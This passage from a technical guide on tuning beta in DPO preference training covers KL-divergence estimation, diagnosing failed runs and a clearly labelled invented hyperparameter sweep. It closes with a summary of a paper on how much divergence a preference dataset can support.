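The estimate is biased unless the samples come from the policy's full distribution, at temperature 1 and with no unlikely tokens excluded. The log-probabilities should include the end-of-sequence token, whose probability can change a great deal at small betas.

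One can predict the noise in this estimate. Averaged over the policy's responses, $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta = e^{-L}$ equals 1, because the reference's probabilities sum to one. If $L$ is roughly normally distributed, this is possible only when its variance is twice its mean. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\text{KL}}{n}}$$

With 256 responses, the estimate of a 20-nat divergence has a standard error of 0.4 nats, or 2 per cent, compared with 0.06 nats, or 12 per cent, for a divergence of 0.5 nats. When the true divergence is close to zero, the estimate can be negative.

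Real estimates are noisier, because the policy moves further on some prompts than on others. If the divergence averages 20 nats with a standard deviation of 10 across prompts, the standard error with 256 prompts rises from 0.4 to 0.7 nats. Sampling more responses to the same prompts doesn't reduce this part of the error, so it is better to use more prompts.

A less noisy method uses the full next-token distributions. At each position of a sampled response, one computes the exact KL divergence between the policy's distribution over the next token and the reference's, then adds up these values:

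$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The two methods give the same result on average, but this one never gives a negative value. The original DPO paper used it to measure divergence. This method requires the logits for the whole vocabulary at every position, which take more memory than the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens.

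Recording divergence both per response and per token helps, because small betas often make answers longer, and a longer answer can have a larger total divergence even if the policy hasn't changed more at each token. Published figures also differ in which measure they use.

### Comparing quality at each divergence

Plotting answer quality against KL divergence, with one point for each checkpoint, helps compare settings of beta and the learning rate. If every run falls on the same curve, these settings affect quality only through how far they move the policy. If one run lies above the others, its settings produce better answers at the same divergence.

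The quality score should come from held-out prompts and a judge that sees each pair of answers in both orders, with some correction for length. Telling a 53 per cent win rate from 50 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 1,100 prompts, because with 500 the standard error is 2.2 points.

Some models get worse before the end of the first epoch, so the developer should save several checkpoints during it, for example after 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the steps. By default, TRL runs no evaluation during training and saves a checkpoint only every 500 steps, so an epoch of 480 steps leaves no intermediate checkpoints.

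A run may not peak early, though. Interconnects reports that Tulu 2 70B gained about 5 points on AlpacaEval in its first epoch of DPO, another 4 in the second and slightly more in the third. This was a single run, and GPT-4 both labelled the training data and judged the answers, so part of the gain may only reflect GPT-4's preferences. The result still shows why a developer shouldn't stop every run after a quarter of an epoch.

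If an intermediate checkpoint scores best, a shorter run that ends at that step may do even better, because its learning rate would have fallen gradually towards zero by then. In the middle of a longer run, the learning rate is usually still high.

Results also vary with the random seed, which affects the order of the training data, among other things. This matters most near the smallest usable beta, where one run may work well and the next may produce degenerate text. A few repeats can miss the problem, because if a setting fails in one run out of five, three runs will all succeed about half the time. When quality is similar, a beta one step above the smallest usable value is therefore safer, even if three runs at the smallest value went well.

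### Diagnosing a failed run

The DPO loss and the implicit-reward accuracy in the training logs are unreliable for comparing betas. TRL's logged margin includes beta, so a margin of 2 corresponds to 20 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 200 nats at 0.01. The margin has to be divided by beta before comparing runs.

TRL also logs an entropy, which is the average uncertainty of the policy's next-token predictions along the responses in the dataset. It doesn't measure how varied the policy's own answers are, because a policy can be uncertain on the dataset's responses and still generate almost the same answer every time. A fall in the logged rewards is not a sign of failure, and Interconnects calls it normal.

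The average sigmoid weight, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, is more informative and adds almost no overhead to record. It has to be computed for each training pair before averaging, because the average margin can hide pairs that are still active. If $\beta\Delta$ is 8 for half the pairs and −1 for the other half, its average is 3.5, which would correspond to a weight of 0.03, but the true average weight is 0.37.

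This number distinguishes two failures that look the same from outside. In both a dead zone and a saturated run, the policy stays close to the reference, but the weight remains near 0.5 in a dead zone and falls far below it in a saturated run. The remedies differ:

| Problem | Signs | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone, or a run that ended too early | KL divergence and Delta are still small, and the average sigmoid weight is close to 0.5 | Raise the learning rate or train longer. Under SGD, a larger beta also helps |
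| Saturated run | KL divergence levels off early at a low value, and the average sigmoid weight is far below 0.5 | Divide beta by about three, or make the current policy the new reference |
| Over-optimisation | KL divergence keeps growing while the win rate falls below that of an earlier checkpoint. Answers may become much longer or repeat themselves | Go back to the earlier checkpoint, then raise beta or lower the learning rate |
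| Mode collapse | Single answers score well, but several answers to one prompt are far more alike than the reference's | Try an earlier checkpoint or a larger beta. If quality falls too much, give entropy its own weight in the loss |

With Adam and ordinary values of the DPO beta, a true dead zone is unlikely. A policy that has barely moved and has a gradient weight near 0.5 therefore usually needs a higher learning rate, and lowering beta would do almost nothing.

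For a saturated run, a developer can turn on TRL's option to update the reference automatically. By default, this option blends 60 per cent of the policy into the reference every 512 steps, so it has no effect on a shorter run, such as one of 480 steps.

To detect mode collapse, one can sample about 16 answers to each of 100 prompts from both the policy and the reference, at the temperature used in deployment, and compare how much the answers vary. The comparison matters because some starting models already give nearly the same answer every time, and a larger beta would only preserve that. If the policy's answers vary less than the reference's, raising beta may help, but this suggestion is based on the formula for the ideal policy rather than on controlled DPO experiments.

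### An invented sweep

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team trains an 8-billion-parameter chat model on 60,000 preference pairs for one epoch of about 470 steps, using AdamW and the standard summed loss. It tests four betas at two learning rates and compares each trained model's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts with the starting model's answers. A win rate of 50 per cent therefore means no improvement.

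| Beta | Learning rate | KL divergence at the end (nats per response) | Average sigmoid weight at the end | Win rate at the end (per cent) | Best win rate (per cent) and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 × 10^−7 | 3 | 0.15 | 56 | 56, at the end |
| 0.03 | 2 × 10^−7 | 6 | 0.23 | 60 | 60, at the end |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10^−7 | 9 | 0.34 | 62 | 62, at the end |
| 0.003 | 2 × 10^−7 | 10 | 0.44 | 62 | 62, at the end |
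| 0.1 | 1 × 10^−6 | 7 | 0.11 | 60 | 61, after three quarters |
| 0.03 | 1 × 10^−6 | 17 | 0.14 | 65 | 66, after three quarters |
| 0.01 | 1 × 10^−6 | 40 | 0.18 | 60 | 66, after half |
| 0.003 | 1 × 10^−6 | 90 | 0.28 | 41 | 65, after a quarter |

At the lower learning rate, the two smallest betas gave almost the same model. Their sigmoid weights were still high and their win rates were still rising at the end, so the length of the run limited them. If the team had tested only this rate, it would have chosen a beta of 0.01 or less. At the higher rate, a beta of 0.01 lost six points in the second half of the epoch, and a beta of 0.003 ended up worse than the starting model.

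The team then plots win rate against divergence. The points from all eight runs lie close to one curve, which rises until about 15 nats and is clearly lower at 40. The three best checkpoints have divergences between 14 and 16 nats, although their betas differ by a factor of ten. In this example, beta matters because it affects how far the policy moves, and no beta gives a higher win rate at the same divergence.

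With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so 65 and 66 per cent are effectively tied. The team prefers a beta of 0.03 at the higher learning rate because that run loses only one point between its best checkpoint and the end of training, whereas the smaller betas work well only if training stops at the right moment.

The higher learning rate is at the edge of the grid, so the team adds a run with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 3 × 10^−6. It ends at 10 nats and 62 per cent, on the same curve as the other runs and no better than them. Two more seeds at the chosen setting finish at 64 and 66 per cent. Two more seeds at a beta of 0.01, stopped halfway, score 63 and 59 per cent, which confirms that this setting is less reliable.

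The team also samples 16 answers to each of 100 prompts. The starting model gives an average of 10 clearly different answers per prompt and the chosen model gives 8, so variety has fallen without collapsing. Finally, the team tests the chosen model on 1,000 new prompts, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The model scores 64 per cent, and the team keeps a beta of 0.03.

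### How much divergence the data can support

A sweep finds the best KL divergence by trial and error. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives, for a simplified model of preference training, a rule that predicts it from the size of the dataset. Such a rule could let a developer set a KL budget in advance.

In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The policy learns from $M$ comparisons and may diverge from its starting point by at most $K$ nats. Its average reward can then exceed the starting policy's by at most

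$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The term $K$ limits how selective the policy can be. Picking the best of $N$ random responses produces a divergence of at most $\log N$ nats and, for large $N$, raises the reward by about $s\sqrt{2\log N}$. The other term reflects how much the policy can learn from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to any one prompt, and in this model the policy learns nothing about the rest. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, a larger divergence can't raise the bound.

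The budget grows slowly with the amount of data. If every response is relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$), 60,000 comparisons support about 11.7 nats, and ten times as many add only 2.3. If 1 per cent are relevant, 60,000 comparisons support 7.1 nats. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitably chosen dataset can achieve a gain of the same form, with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of the data term. For 60,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, that is 5.8 nats, so the theory determines the budget only to within about a factor of two, even when $p$ is known.

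To test the predicted growth, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each small model to select or reweight responses from a fixed language model, and recorded the highest true reward it could reach. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ plus a constant explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0 per cent for a curve based on $\log M$ and 80.3 per cent for one based on $\sqrt{M}$.

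This is good evidence that more data helps slowly, but it barely distinguishes $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. The fits also describe the reward at the peak, while a developer needs to know the divergence at which the peak occurs. The experiments did not train a language model on the preferences, and Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

DPO policies often diverge much further than these budgets allow. In Kruzhilov's comparison on UltraFeedback, the better of the two settings reached 0.278 nats per token, or 111 nats for a 400-token answer, which is more than nine times the 11.7 nats above. A tighter setting might have scored higher, but training also changes style and wording, which increases divergence without affecting the reward. Selecting the best of several responses adds much less divergence of this kind.

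Even an exact budget wouldn't determine beta for a real run, where the divergence also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. It would do so only for the ideal policy. If the rewards of the reference's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the closed-form optimum has a KL divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$, which gives

$$\beta = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2K}}$$

By this formula, with a $p$ of 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 6,000 to 60,000 raises the budget from 9.4 to 11.7 nats and lowers beta by about 10 per cent. Neighbouring betas in a typical sweep differ by a factor of three, so even a tenfold increase in data would not change which one to choose.
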